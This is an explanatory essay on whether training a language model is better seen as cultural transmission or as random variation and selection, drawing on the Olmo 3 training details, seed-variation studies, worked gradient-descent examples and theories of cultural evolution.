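# Is training a language model on human writing a form of cultural transmission or of random variation and selection?

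## What is being compared, and at which level

A large language model is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It produces text by predicting what comes next. Its developers set the numbers to random values, then run a training procedure that changes them little by little until the program can continue human writing well. The finished system can answer questions, write code and hold a conversation, though nobody wrote rules for doing these things.

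Some people compare training a language model with biological evolution, in which random variants arise and selection keeps those that do well. Others compare it with cultural transmission, in which a learner takes over what earlier people worked out. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, care which comparison is right because it affects how well a model's motives can be predicted from its training. If training works by random variation and selection, a model might end up pursuing almost anything that happened to score well. If it is closer to learning from people, the training text is a guide to the model's character, good and bad. The subtitle of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) states a thesis of this second kind, that discourse about AI causes self-fulfilling alignment or misalignment.

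### How a language model is made

Developers train a language model on a body of text called a corpus. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes corpora that consist mainly of text from the web, with books, Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code added. Most companies don't publish the details of their corpora, but the Allen Institute for AI does, so its model Olmo 3 is a useful example. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a main corpus of about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Web pages make up 76.1% of it.

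Developers filter web text heavily to build the training corpus. In one scheme that Ettinger and colleagues use as an illustration, a classifier scores pages for quality, and the developers discard the lowest 40% and include the top 5% seven times. The model therefore trains on some writing many times and on some not at all, according to rules that people made.

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Jurafsky and Martin's hypothetical example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The corpus contains the right answer, "all", so nobody has to label anything. Whatever the model predicted, the training procedure then adds the true word to the text and moves on to the next position.

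A number called the cross-entropy loss measures how bad each prediction was. For a single position it is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose an early version of the model gives "all" a probability of 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If further training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. Another rise of the same size, to 0.8, brings it down only to 0.22, while a model that had given "all" a mere 0.01 would have a loss of 4.61. The penalty is steepest where the model gave the true word almost no chance. Training works on the average of these losses over many positions.

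That average can't fall to zero on human writing, because the same words are followed by different words on different occasions. If a phrase occurs ten times in the corpus, followed by "all" seven times and "the" three times, a model gets the lowest average loss on it by giving "all" a probability of 0.7 and "the" 0.3. Izzo (2026) makes the general point in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that a model able to represent any function would minimise its pretraining loss by reproducing the corpus's frequencies. What people wrote therefore sets the target for training, but real models reach it only partly. Izzo compared the predictions of models with up to 12 billion parameters against those frequencies, on a sample balanced for the length and commonness of the phrases, and found a near-perfect match for 20% of the sample and a long tail of large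 mismatches. A language model will also continue phrases that the corpus doesn't contain, for which there are no frequencies to reproduce. It then has to generalise, and how it does so depends partly on its design.

Gradient descent does the adjusting. A parameter is one of the model's adjustable numbers, and for every parameter the procedure calculates the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter went up slightly. It then moves all of them at once, each by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss:

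new value = old value − (step size × slope)

The probabilities of all the candidates always sum to one, so raising the probability of "all" takes probability away from the others. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) works out this side effect in detail. A genetic mutation involves no such calculation, which is one reason to doubt that mutations and training updates are alike. Each update for the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters, used about 4.2 million tokens, so one pass through the 5.9 trillion tokens takes roughly 1.4 million updates.

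Jurafsky and Martin use example sentences to show that learning to predict words can also teach a model other things. To predict the end of "The square root of 4 is 2", a model needs some arithmetic, and to predict "Virginia Woolf" after a mention of *A Room of One's Own*, it needs a fact about literature. Their last example is "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences may learn to associate professors with men. The loss is computed the same way whether a pattern in the text reflects a fact or a prejudice.

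A pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into a helpful assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses, using the same loss as in pretraining. Then a rater, usually a person, picks the better of two responses, and developers train the model to make that response more probable. Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* credits pretraining with the model's knowledge, fluency and broad capabilities, and the later stages with changes such as the question-and-answer format and better performance on verifiable questions.

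Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. Token counts are a poor measure of influence on behaviour, though, and the two stages can also differ in what counts as correct. In pretraining, a prediction is correct if it matches what the writer put next, while in some post-training a program scores the model's own attempts by whether they worked. A comparison that fits one kind of training may therefore fit the other badly.

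### A way of inheriting and a source of novelty

The standard test for the evolutionary comparison comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations. While these principles hold, the population will evolve.

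The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks the last principle is too strict. His *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) describes a population in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, but in the next generation height makes no difference to the number of offspring. The population has grown taller even though parents did not pass on their reproductive success. Lewontin's later wording requires only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait, and the usual short list of conditions follows it: variation, heredity and differential reproduction. The resemblance needn't be close. Parents and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations.

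This list doesn't specify a mechanism of inheritance or a source of variation. Lewontin said explicitly that the population would evolve whether the resemblance came through genes, the rest of the cell or culture. Godfrey-Smith holds that natural selection can act on variation that is already biased in a useful direction, although selection then explains less of the result. Not everyone agrees, and he cites as an example a 1999 article by Lewontin and the historian Joseph Fracchia, which does require variation to be random.

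Cultural transmission is the passing on of information or behaviour by learning from others, or from what they have made, rather than by genes. This is close to Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's definition of culture, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) treats as typical of the field. They define culture as information that can affect how individuals behave and that they have acquired from others of their own species through teaching, imitation or other social learning.

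The question "cultural transmission or random variation?" seems to compare two different kinds of thing. Cultural transmission is a form of inheritance, in which something passes from one holder to the next, while random variation is a source of new versions. The same process can therefore involve both.

Cultural transmission can occur with either accidental or directed variation, and random variation and selection can occur without culture. When a scribe makes slips in copying a manuscript and later scribes copy them, the text is transmitted culturally, but its variants arise by accident. A cook who learns a soup from his mother and halves the salt because he finds it too salty has also learned the recipe culturally, but he changes it deliberately. Students of cultural evolution call this guided variation. Lewontin describes an example of random variation without culture, in which Sol Spiegelman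 and colleagues put a strand of RNA into a mixture with an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying errors produced mutants, and under the right conditions some mutants copied faster and took over. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, the original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and one resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes.

A process can also involve neither cultural transmission nor random variation and selection. Somebody who uses gradient descent to fit a curve to the temperatures of a cooling piece of metal is making calculated corrections, not random ones, and the data come from a thermometer. Language models are also trained by gradient descent, so anything cultural about their training has to come from the corpus or from the people who choose examples and rewards.

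Abundant variety does not guarantee heredity. Lewontin summarises an account of the origin of life in which the earliest organic molecules were of many kinds, but none served as a template for another. Because the molecules did not reproduce, selection could not act on them.

Whether variation is random or guided, whether inheritance is cultural or genetic, and whether selection is at work are three separate questions. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, proving that parameter updates are not random does not show that a model inherits anything from human culture, and tracing some of a model's habits to human text does not rule out that chance produced others.

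### Three levels of comparison

Even when the terms are kept distinct, two people discussing evolution in AI may be talking about different levels. In biology, Lewontin's principles apply to molecules, cells, organisms and whole populations, and what holds for one of these may fail for another. In his example of the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle inside the cell crowds out the normal particle, but moulds that carry only the mutant die. Selection favours the mutant among particles but the normal form among moulds, so whether "selection favours the mutant" is true depends on which population the speaker means.

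The comparison can be made within a single training run of a language model, by likening each update to a generation. The successive generations are then settings of the model's parameters. For example, one update might leave the model slightly more likely to put "all" after "So long and thanks for". An ordinary run has only one current setting at a time and no population of rivals, so it is hard to see how one setting could leave more offspring than another.

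The comparison can also treat the whole passage from corpus to model, all 1.4 million updates, as a single event. For example, people have written that *A Room of One's Own* is by Virginia Woolf, and the trained model can now complete that sentence. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) argues at this level. It classes language models as cultural technologies, along with writing, print and libraries, and proposes using them to find out which abilities can come from cultural transmission alone. Its argument barely involves the steps by which the parameters changed.

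Models also form successions, as do the texts they write. IBM released a model called Granite 3.1 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Other developers adapted it, and others adapted those versions. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 147 models in that family over five generations, within a survey of 1.86 million models. *LLM DNA* (2025) gives evidence that such families are more than nominal. It built a tree from how models function, without using release dates, and the tree generally matched the known lines of descent. Text also connects models. After its main pretraining, Olmo 3 trained on a further mix of 100 billion tokens, more than half of which Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. Some of the synthetic text came from other companies' models, including mathematical web pages rewritten by Qwen3.

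Training is random in some respects, since the starting values of the parameters and the order in which the text arrives are both random. Izzo compared models that shared a design and a corpus but differed in starting values and text order. At the smallest size, 70 million parameters, two runs differed from each other, on average, by more than a run differed from the corpus frequencies. At the two larger sizes, separate runs were closer to each other than to the corpus, so chance in the procedure mattered less as models grew. Calling training random is therefore accurate about the starting values and text order, but increasingly misleading about how the corpus shapes the finished model as models grow, at least for these models, which are tiny by commercial standards. The result does not fully support faithful copying either. If separate runs agree with each other while departing from the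 text, something they share, such as the design of the network, must be making them depart from it in similar ways.

The claim that models learn from people has a similar weakness. It describes training on a mostly human corpus quite well, but it is at best indirectly true of a series of models in which one trains on pages that another has rewritten.

Random variation can also occur in the choice of training text. To decide how much of each kind of text to include, the Olmo 3 developers trained many small models, each on a different mixture drawn at random. They measured how the small models performed, fitted equations that predict performance from the mixture, and calculated the mixture with the best predicted score, which gave far more weight to pages on science and software. Much as in evolution, the variants were random and their performance guided the selection. But the random variation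 was in the composition of the corpus. The parameters of every small model changed by calculated steps, and none of those models passed its parameters on to Olmo 3.

Directed change is also common among published models. Laufer and colleagues found that two models adapted from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, whereas small random changes should produce the reverse. They attribute this to fast, directed change, in which many developers alter the same features in the same way, for example by dropping languages other than English. The measurements come from the descriptions that developers publish with their models, such as licence, language and intended task, so they are much stronger evidence about how people modify and label models than about how the models behave.

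On the forum LessWrong, bturtel asks whether today's models meet Lewontin's criteria, and treats natural selection as a force that shapes AI regardless of what a few powerful actors decide. That claim is about populations of models, in which some designs spread and others disappear. Even if it is right, it gives no reason to think that the updates inside a training run resemble mutations, or that a model's motives are unrelated to the text it learned from.

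## Random variation, and whether a gradient step resembles a mutation

When biologists call mutations random, they mean that a mutation doesn't arise because it would be useful. A drought may favour plants with thicker leaves, but it doesn't make mutations for thicker leaves more common than mutations for thinner ones. Mutations that are random in this sense still have causes, such as ultraviolet light and mistakes cells make when they copy DNA, and some changes to DNA happen much more often than others.

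A process can involve chance without being random in this sense. Suppose an editor picks ten pages of a manuscript by lot and corrects the mistakes on them. Chance determines which pages improve, but the corrections are deliberate. Training a language model also involves chance, for instance in the choice of text for each update. The comparison with mutation depends on how the procedure turns that text into a change in the parameters.

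### The argument that training is evolution

In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue that training a language model is a very fast form of Darwinian evolution. They are responding to a dispute about grammar. Noam Chomsky holds that children are born with a universal grammar that lets them master a language from limited evidence. Critics such as Steven Piantadosi reply that language models acquire grammar without one. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro contend that if training is evolution and not learning, we can infer nothing from the models' success about how a child acquires language.

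They define evolution as "blind variation and environmental selection operating over populations across generations", and they match each part of the definition to something in training. The population is the space of possible values for a model's parameters. Random starting values supply the first variation, and each step of gradient descent is a small mutation. The corpus is the environment, and prediction error is the selection pressure. A model that predicts human text badly "dies", though they say that survival and death are metaphors. The network's design is a "digital genome" that limits what a model can become without fixing what it will know about any particular language.

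Grammar then appears by convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar traits under similar pressures, as birds and bats both developed wings. One of their examples is the Dutch phrase "dat is" ("that is"), which speakers can shorten to "das" in some sentences but not in "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is"). No parent teaches children this rule. According to van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, a model learns to follow it because parameter settings that break it make worse predictions and gradually disappear.

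One weakness of the argument is that it treats possible parameter settings as a population. Possible settings don't reproduce, any more than possible genomes do, and natural selection acts only on genomes that some organism carries. An ordinary training run has only one current setting, which it adjusts until the model predicts better. Settings that break the Dutch rule therefore don't die out while their rivals multiply.

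Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro are wrong by a wide margin when they write that a modern model goes through billions of updates, and more generations of selection than the whole history of life. One pass through Olmo 3's main corpus takes about 1.4 million updates, while even a lineage that reproduced only once a year would have had more than three billion generations since life began. They also estimate, using a figure they got from ChatGPT, that a person would need 2,855 years to read the training text of GPT-3, an older model. But quantity can't distinguish evolution from learning, since a person who spent 2,855 years reading would still be learning.

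A corpus is also not much like a habitat, because it supplies the right answer for every prediction, and gradient descent uses that answer to adjust the model. A desert determines which plants do well, but it contains no instructions for building a cactus.

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's "digital genome" conflicts with the rest of their argument. If gradient steps are mutations, the genome must be the parameters, because those are what gradient steps change. If the genome is instead the network's design, it stays fixed during training, much as an animal's genes stay fixed while the animal learns. Training would then resemble learning within a lifetime, which is the view they set out to replace. They are right, though, that a network is not a blank slate, and this alone weakens the inference from models to children, whether or not training is evolution.

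In convergent evolution, two lineages reach the same trait independently, as bats and birds did with wings. A language model trains on sentences written by people who already follow the grammar in question, so it could have inherited its grammar from them. The test that van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro propose would not distinguish inheritance from convergence. They predict that a trained model would learn an unfamiliar human language from little data but struggle with an invented one that violates universal grammar. A model that had only learned the common patterns of human languages from its corpus might do the same.

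### Trying a change and calculating one

The remaining premise is that a step of gradient descent is a small mutation. A model with two parameters, x and y, is enough to show how the two differ. Suppose the model's loss is x² + y², which is lowest at x = 0 and y = 0, and training starts at x = 3 and y = 4, where the loss is 25.

Trial and error changes the parameters in an arbitrary direction, measures the loss again and keeps the change if the loss has fallen. Gradient descent first calculates the slope of the loss for each parameter. Here the slopes are 2x = 6 and 2y = 8, so with a step size of 0.1 it subtracts 0.6 from x and 0.8 from y. The table compares this step with three arbitrary changes of the same length from the same starting point.

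| Change in x and y | New setting | New loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0, 0 | 4.0, 4.0 | 32.0 | rejected |
| −0.8, +0.6 | 2.2, 4.6 | 26.0 | rejected |
| +0.6, −0.8 | 3.6, 3.2 | 23.2 | kept |
| −0.6, −0.8 (gradient descent) | 2.4, 3.2 | 16.0 | made without a trial |

Trial and error took three attempts to find an improvement, and a smaller one than gradient descent made in its first step. Gradient descent used the slopes to determine which way to go, so it didn't generate variants and discard the poor ones.

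With two parameters, trial and error is only a mild handicap. A little under half of all changes of this length lower the loss, so it soon finds a useful one. The handicap grows with the number of parameters, d. The calculation that follows uses a change of length 1 in a random direction.

 The squares of its d components add up to 1, and no direction is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The part of the change that lies along the slope is therefore typically about

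1/√d

of its whole length. For two parameters that is 0.71, for a hundred it is 0.1, and for a billion it is about 0.00003, or 3 parts in 100,000. Nearly all of the change goes sideways. If the loss were the sum of the squares of a billion parameters, the best possible step along a random line would remove on average a billionth of the loss, while the best step along the slope would remove all of it. Real loss surfaces are much less regular than this, but random directions miss the slope just as badly on them. Calculating all the slopes, meanwhile, costs only a few times as much as measuring the loss once.

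Developers can train language models with random changes. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a method that adds random changes to many copies of a model, scores the copies and combines the changes into one update, weighted according to the scores. Its experiments include a language model trained from scratch, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. The method doesn't need the extra memory that calculating slopes requires, and it can work with coarsely rounded parameters, which cause difficulties for gradient descent. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), an analysis of the same method, describes a drawback. For a block of m × n parameters, the variance of the estimated update contains a factor of mn + 1, so it grows roughly with the number of parameters. The changes this method adds to the copies are random with respect to usefulness, and ordinary pretraining contains nothing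 like them.

### When mutations follow the slope

Defenders of the evolutionary comparison can reply that many small mutations, filtered by selection, follow much the same path as gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved a result of this kind in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. Their procedure adds an independent random number to every parameter of a network and keeps the change only if the loss does not rise. When the changes are tiny, the procedure rejects about half of them because they would raise the loss. The rest tend to move the network slightly down the gradient, and their components in other directions cancel on average. The result holds for a single network mutated repeatedly, so it does not require a population.

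If σ is the standard deviation of the random number added to each parameter, the average progress per trial is

σ / √(2π)

in the direction of steepest descent. The whole mutation has a length of about σ√N, where N is the number of parameters, so progress is a fraction 1/√(2πN) of the distance tried. This agrees with the earlier calculation, apart from a constant factor. For a billion parameters, it would take about 79,000 trials to advance by the length of one mutation, and by the same formulas the network would meanwhile have wandered about 200 times as far sideways. The average over many runs hides this wandering.

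Whitelam and colleagues tested the theory on networks that learned to reproduce a sine curve. The average of 1,000 mutating networks with 90 parameters each closely followed gradient descent, and the average of 100 with 7,489 parameters each was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. The agreement weakened as the mutations grew. Larger mutations could still lead to learning, but by a different path, and very large ones would prevent learning in any practical amount of time. The proof also doesn't cover more elaborate evolutionary methods, such as those in which networks exchange information or change their structure.

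A similar derivation works for a simplified model of natural selection. A parent has two slightly mutated offspring, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent. As the mutations shrink towards zero, the average step follows the gradient of fitness. The model assumes a fixed measure of fitness, a genome of continuously adjustable numbers, mutations that are equally likely in every direction, and no exchange of genes. A second version allows a large population with gene exchange, provided that genes eventually mix throughout the population, which rules out new species. Real organisms meet none of these conditions exactly. For instance, their genomes consist of discrete units, and their fitness often depends on what other organisms do.

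Whether speciation matters here depends on the purpose of the comparison. A population on a complicated loss surface might split into lineages that move toward different places, while a training run follows one path. Someone who only wants to know what a single trained model will be like can reasonably ignore this difference. Step size is a smaller difficulty. In plain gradient descent, step length is proportional to the slope's steepness, whereas in the strict version of Whitelam and colleagues' procedure, the average step is equally long on steep and gentle slopes. But developers routinely use versions of gradient descent that also rescale their steps.

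Gradient steps and mutations differ more seriously in their noise. In pretraining, the noise comes from which text is sampled for each update. The gradient from a passage can raise two parameters together, even if other passages later reverse the change, whereas random mutations change each parameter independently. The random part of a training step therefore still carries information about human writing, unlike the random part of a mutation.

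Even if gradient descent were exactly equivalent to random mutation and selection, that wouldn't settle where a model's content comes from. In both procedures, the corpus defines the loss. A model that reached a low loss by either one would tend to continue "So long and thanks for" with "all", because that is how the text goes on. Random variation makes the search slower and each path less predictable, but the result still depends on the corpus. How much the path matters depends on how many different models would predict the text about equally well, which researchers can study by training the same model several times.

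### Repeating pretraining with different seeds

A number called the random seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the text, so developers can change it and repeat a run with everything else unchanged. Neither the initial parameters nor the order depends on what would be useful, but an ordinary run uses the starting values the seed produces without selecting among alternatives.

The largest public set of such repetitions comes from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*.

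In one study, researchers trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Every run took 143,000 steps on the same English corpus. Across seeds, the models had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and improved at about the same points in training. Information about grammar and meaning also appeared in their internal states at similar times. Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, had sudden jumps in the loss and lower final accuracy.

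Average scores also vary little between runs in newer experiments with larger models. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports test scores for models trained on randomly chosen web text, with a standard deviation across three training seeds of about half a percentage point at 1.34 billion parameters and less than a tenth of a point at 3.33 billion. Three seeds give only a rough estimate. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three ordinary pretraining runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tasks, but their scores on a grammar test differed by as much as 1.6 points.

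The models also develop in similar ways. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the same large-scale internal structure in four runs with different seeds. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that broadly the same kinds of text contributed most at each stage across the PolyPythias runs, except in one of the two that failed. The order of the text seemed to matter slightly more than the initial parameters.

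Models with similar average scores can still answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared models' choices question by question, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between models that differed only in their seed was about 0.5. These were small models that got many questions wrong, and a slight change may be enough to alter the answer of a model that is close to guessing. Measures of gender bias also varied considerably between runs, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute more to unreliable tests than to real differences in bias.

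A little randomness is enough to make training runs diverge. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters on a small corpus, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial parameters and the text order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial parameters did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Five runs are too few to establish such small differences, but either source alone evidently produced most of the variation. Averaging the predictions of several of these models gave a lower loss, which suggests that they made partly different mistakes.

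Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five runs at each model size gave to possible next tokens. At the start, every model treated all tokens as nearly equally likely. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs grew more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, while they were beginning to use context, even though each was still getting better at predicting the text. Models can move apart from each other while getting closer to the same target if they approach it from different sides. After that, the runs slowly became more alike again, and larger models did so faster. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they began.

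The runs agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended further apart than they had started. Chance therefore seems to matter most where the corpus has the fewest examples. If the same is true of behaviour, two runs should differ most in situations that people have seldom written about. These experiments did not test that. They measured next-word prediction, internal structure and performance on standard tests. Their models were also small by commercial standards.

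## Cultural transmission, and whether training meets the definition

The training corpus evidently supplies much of what a model ends up with. Whether acquiring this from text counts as cultural transmission depends on the definition. Researchers who study culture disagree about the definition, and in particular about how much people copy what others know and how much they work it out again for themselves.

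### How people learn from each other

The modern theory of cultural evolution dates from the 1970s and early 1980s, when the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman adapted mathematical models from population genetics to traits that people learn. In their models, a child gets her genes only from her parents but can learn from her parents, other adults or other children. A new word can therefore spread through a school in a term, which is too fast for a gene.

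Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson concentrated on what learners do with the material. In guided variation, learners change it, as when a cook halves the salt in his mother's soup. Content bias is a preference among existing versions. If many cooks taste their neighbours' soups and adopt the least salty recipe, salty soups become rare without anyone inventing a new recipe. Learners also prefer to learn from successful people, sometimes for poor reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes fieldwork in Fiji in which a reputation for success in one activity, such as growing yams, predicted whether others would ask for advice about another, such as fishing.

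Conformist bias is an exaggerated tendency to adopt whatever is most common. Suppose 70% of households put leeks in their soup. A new household that copies one neighbour at random has a 70% chance of using leeks, so the share stays where it is. If it asks three neighbours and does what most of them do, the chance is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

which adds the case of three leek-using neighbours to the case of exactly two. If every new household follows this rule, leeks reach 78% in the next generation and 88% in the one after.

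Conformity can also make up for inaccurate copying, as the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and Boyd showed with a mathematical model in 1998. Suppose 90% of households put leeks in the soup, but an observer mistakes what a neighbour does one time in ten. If each household copies one neighbour, the share using leeks drops to 82% and keeps falling towards half. If each household instead observes three neighbours and follows the majority, with the same error rate, the share is 91%, so the population keeps its recipe even though every household copies poorly.

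Whether a language model is conformist depends on how people run it. Suppose a model has learned to continue a phrase with "all" seven times in ten and with "the" three times. It will reproduce that mixture if its operators let it pick words in proportion to their probabilities, but it will always write "all" if they set it to pick the most probable word.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that copying explains much of culture. A guest who enjoys a sponge cake can bake one at home without seeing her host's recipe. She already knows how to make one, or she works out a method from what she knows about baking, and the cakes come out alike because she and her host share that knowledge. Such reconstructions tend to return to certain forms, which Sperber calls attractors. A form can be an attractor without appealing to anyone. If an engineering problem has only a few good, easy-to-find solutions,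 people will keep arriving at them without imitating each other.

Something similar seems to happen in training, since separate runs of Izzo's larger models departed from the corpus in similar ways. On Sperber's view, this is no reason to deny transmission, because human learners also depart from their sources in similar ways. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) argues, crediting Sperber, that culture always passes between minds through some external form, such as speech, diagrams or a demonstration. Like models, people have only the outward traces of what someone else knows and must rebuild the rest.

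Richard Dawkins's theory of memes is stricter. It treats tunes, ideas and ways of making pots as units that copy themselves faithfully, as genes do. Language models fit this theory poorly, since most of what they can do comes from blending a great many texts. But human beliefs can also lack a single source, as when a villager who grows up among believers comes to believe in God. Few researchers outside the small school of memetics think that faithful self-copying units are widespread in culture, so a model's failure to meet this standard is only weak evidence against calling its training cultural transmission.

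### Whether cultural change is Darwinian

Darwin thought natural selection applied to languages. He endorsed the view that words and grammatical forms struggle for existence, with the shorter and easier ones gaining ground. Alex Mesoudi defends a modern version of this idea for culture in general. He argues that culture has the key Darwinian properties: people's beliefs and techniques vary, learners inherit them, and some spread at the expense of others.

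The psychologist Liane Gabora disagrees. She argues that people generate ideas with some purpose rather than at random, and that they pass on what they have acquired during their lives, often to people who aren't their descendants. Fracchia and Lewontin go further and deny that culture contains anything like biological reproduction or natural selection. They think that explaining a cultural change requires telling the history of the group concerned, including who had power over whom.

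Gabora objects that cultural traits pass between unrelated individuals and that cultural variation is purposeful. The first point is weaker, because bacteria also pass genes to unrelated neighbours, and biologists still think they evolve by natural selection. The point about purposeful variation is more serious. If selection can act on variation that is already biased, as Godfrey-Smith holds, Mesoudi can accept Gabora's facts and keep his conclusion, but selection then explains less. For example, if a potter thinks of a better handle and everyone adopts it, the potter's thinking explains most of the change.

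Both sides accept that people learn from one another, so training could count as cultural transmission whichever is right. But even if culture evolves and training is cultural, it doesn't follow that a model's traits are as accidental as the products of mutation. Gabora rejects the idea that cultural variation is blind, and Mesoudi's argument doesn't depend on it.

### Five criteria and five cases

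Richerson and Boyd's definition of culture contains four conditions: the content comes from others, the holder learned it from them or from things they made, it stays with the holder, and it affects what the holder does. For transmission, the holder must also be able to pass the content on, or the tradition ends there. The table applies these criteria to a language model and to four other holders of human writing or speech.

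| | Comes from others | Learned | Persists | Affects behaviour | Can be passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopier | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Library | yes | no | yes | hardly | yes |
| Word-frequency table | yes | by counting only | yes | only through a program that uses it | yes |
| Child | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Language model | yes | yes, in a broad sense | yes | yes | yes |

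A photocopier can reproduce a page perfectly without being changed by it. A library keeps the books it receives, but their contents have almost no effect on how it works.

The word-frequency table is a harder case. It lists how often each word in a corpus follows each other word, and a phone keyboard can use it to suggest what to type next. A language model also estimates what comes next, but Shalizi explains that a plain table can't make a prediction after a phrase that never occurred in the corpus. A language model can, because it treats phrases that look different as more or less similar and uses what followed one to predict what will follow another. He calls this smoothing, and it also determines which distinctions the model ignores. Generalising from past cases to new ones is a large part of what people mean by learning, so the model has a much better claim to have learned than the table,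 though they differ only in degree.

Children meet every criterion, but they learn differently from language models. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, contrast a child's interactive learning, which draws on several senses, with a model's exposure to vastly more text. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) likewise notes that children don't learn by reading the internet repeatedly and predicting each word in turn. This difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use models to explain how children acquire language, but it matters less here because the definition requires learning from others without specifying how that learning happens.

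Experiments suggest that young children are undiscriminating about what they learn but much choosier about whom they learn it from. A model can't choose its sources during pretraining because its developers have already chosen them. When developers include the best-rated pages seven times and drop the worst, they apply something like a bias towards respected sources.

Whether a language model fully qualifies depends on three details over which theorists differ. Richerson and Boyd require the learner to belong to the same species as its teachers, and a model doesn't. But a parrot can learn words from its owner, so the same-species clause seems to describe the usual case. They also describe cultural information as a mental state, which would exclude models if models have no minds. Yet they say elsewhere that artefacts store some cultural information, so a mind can't be strictly required to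 hold it.

The last detail matters most. Henrich uses "social learning" for any case in which other people influence what an individual learns, and training on a corpus easily meets that standard if a model counts as an individual at all. He reserves "cultural learning" for cases in which the learner seeks information from others. Pretraining doesn't meet this narrower definition, because developers supply the text and the model doesn't seek anything.

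### A technology or a learner

Some of the best-known writers on models and culture would object to the question, because they think people transmit culture to other people and a language model is one of the means they use. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023; preprint titled *Imitation versus Innovation*), the psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik base their argument on a distinction between two things a mind can do. It can pass on what others think, whether or not that is true, or it can find out how the world works by observing it, acting on it and revising its beliefs when the results are surprising. They argue that predicting text trains a model only to do the first.

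Passing on a practice without understanding it can be useful. Manioc, a starchy root, can release hydrogen cyanide unless people process it carefully. The bitter taste disappears before the food is safe, and symptoms of poisoning appear long after the meal, so a clever individual could hardly have worked out the procedure alone. Henrich argues that it accumulated through small changes made by many people. A cook who follows every step without knowing the reason is safer than one who skips a step that looks unnecessary. Yiu and colleagues discuss the same tendency in children, who will imitate every detail of a demonstration, including those that don't affect the outcome. They claim that culture also needs innovators, and that models aren't among them.

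*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares models to markets and bureaucracies. A price summarizes much information about supply and demand that no buyer needs to know in detail. A language model similarly summarizes a body of writing, losing much of it, and lets people rearrange what is left. Someone who asks a model for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) restates the argument and calls it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

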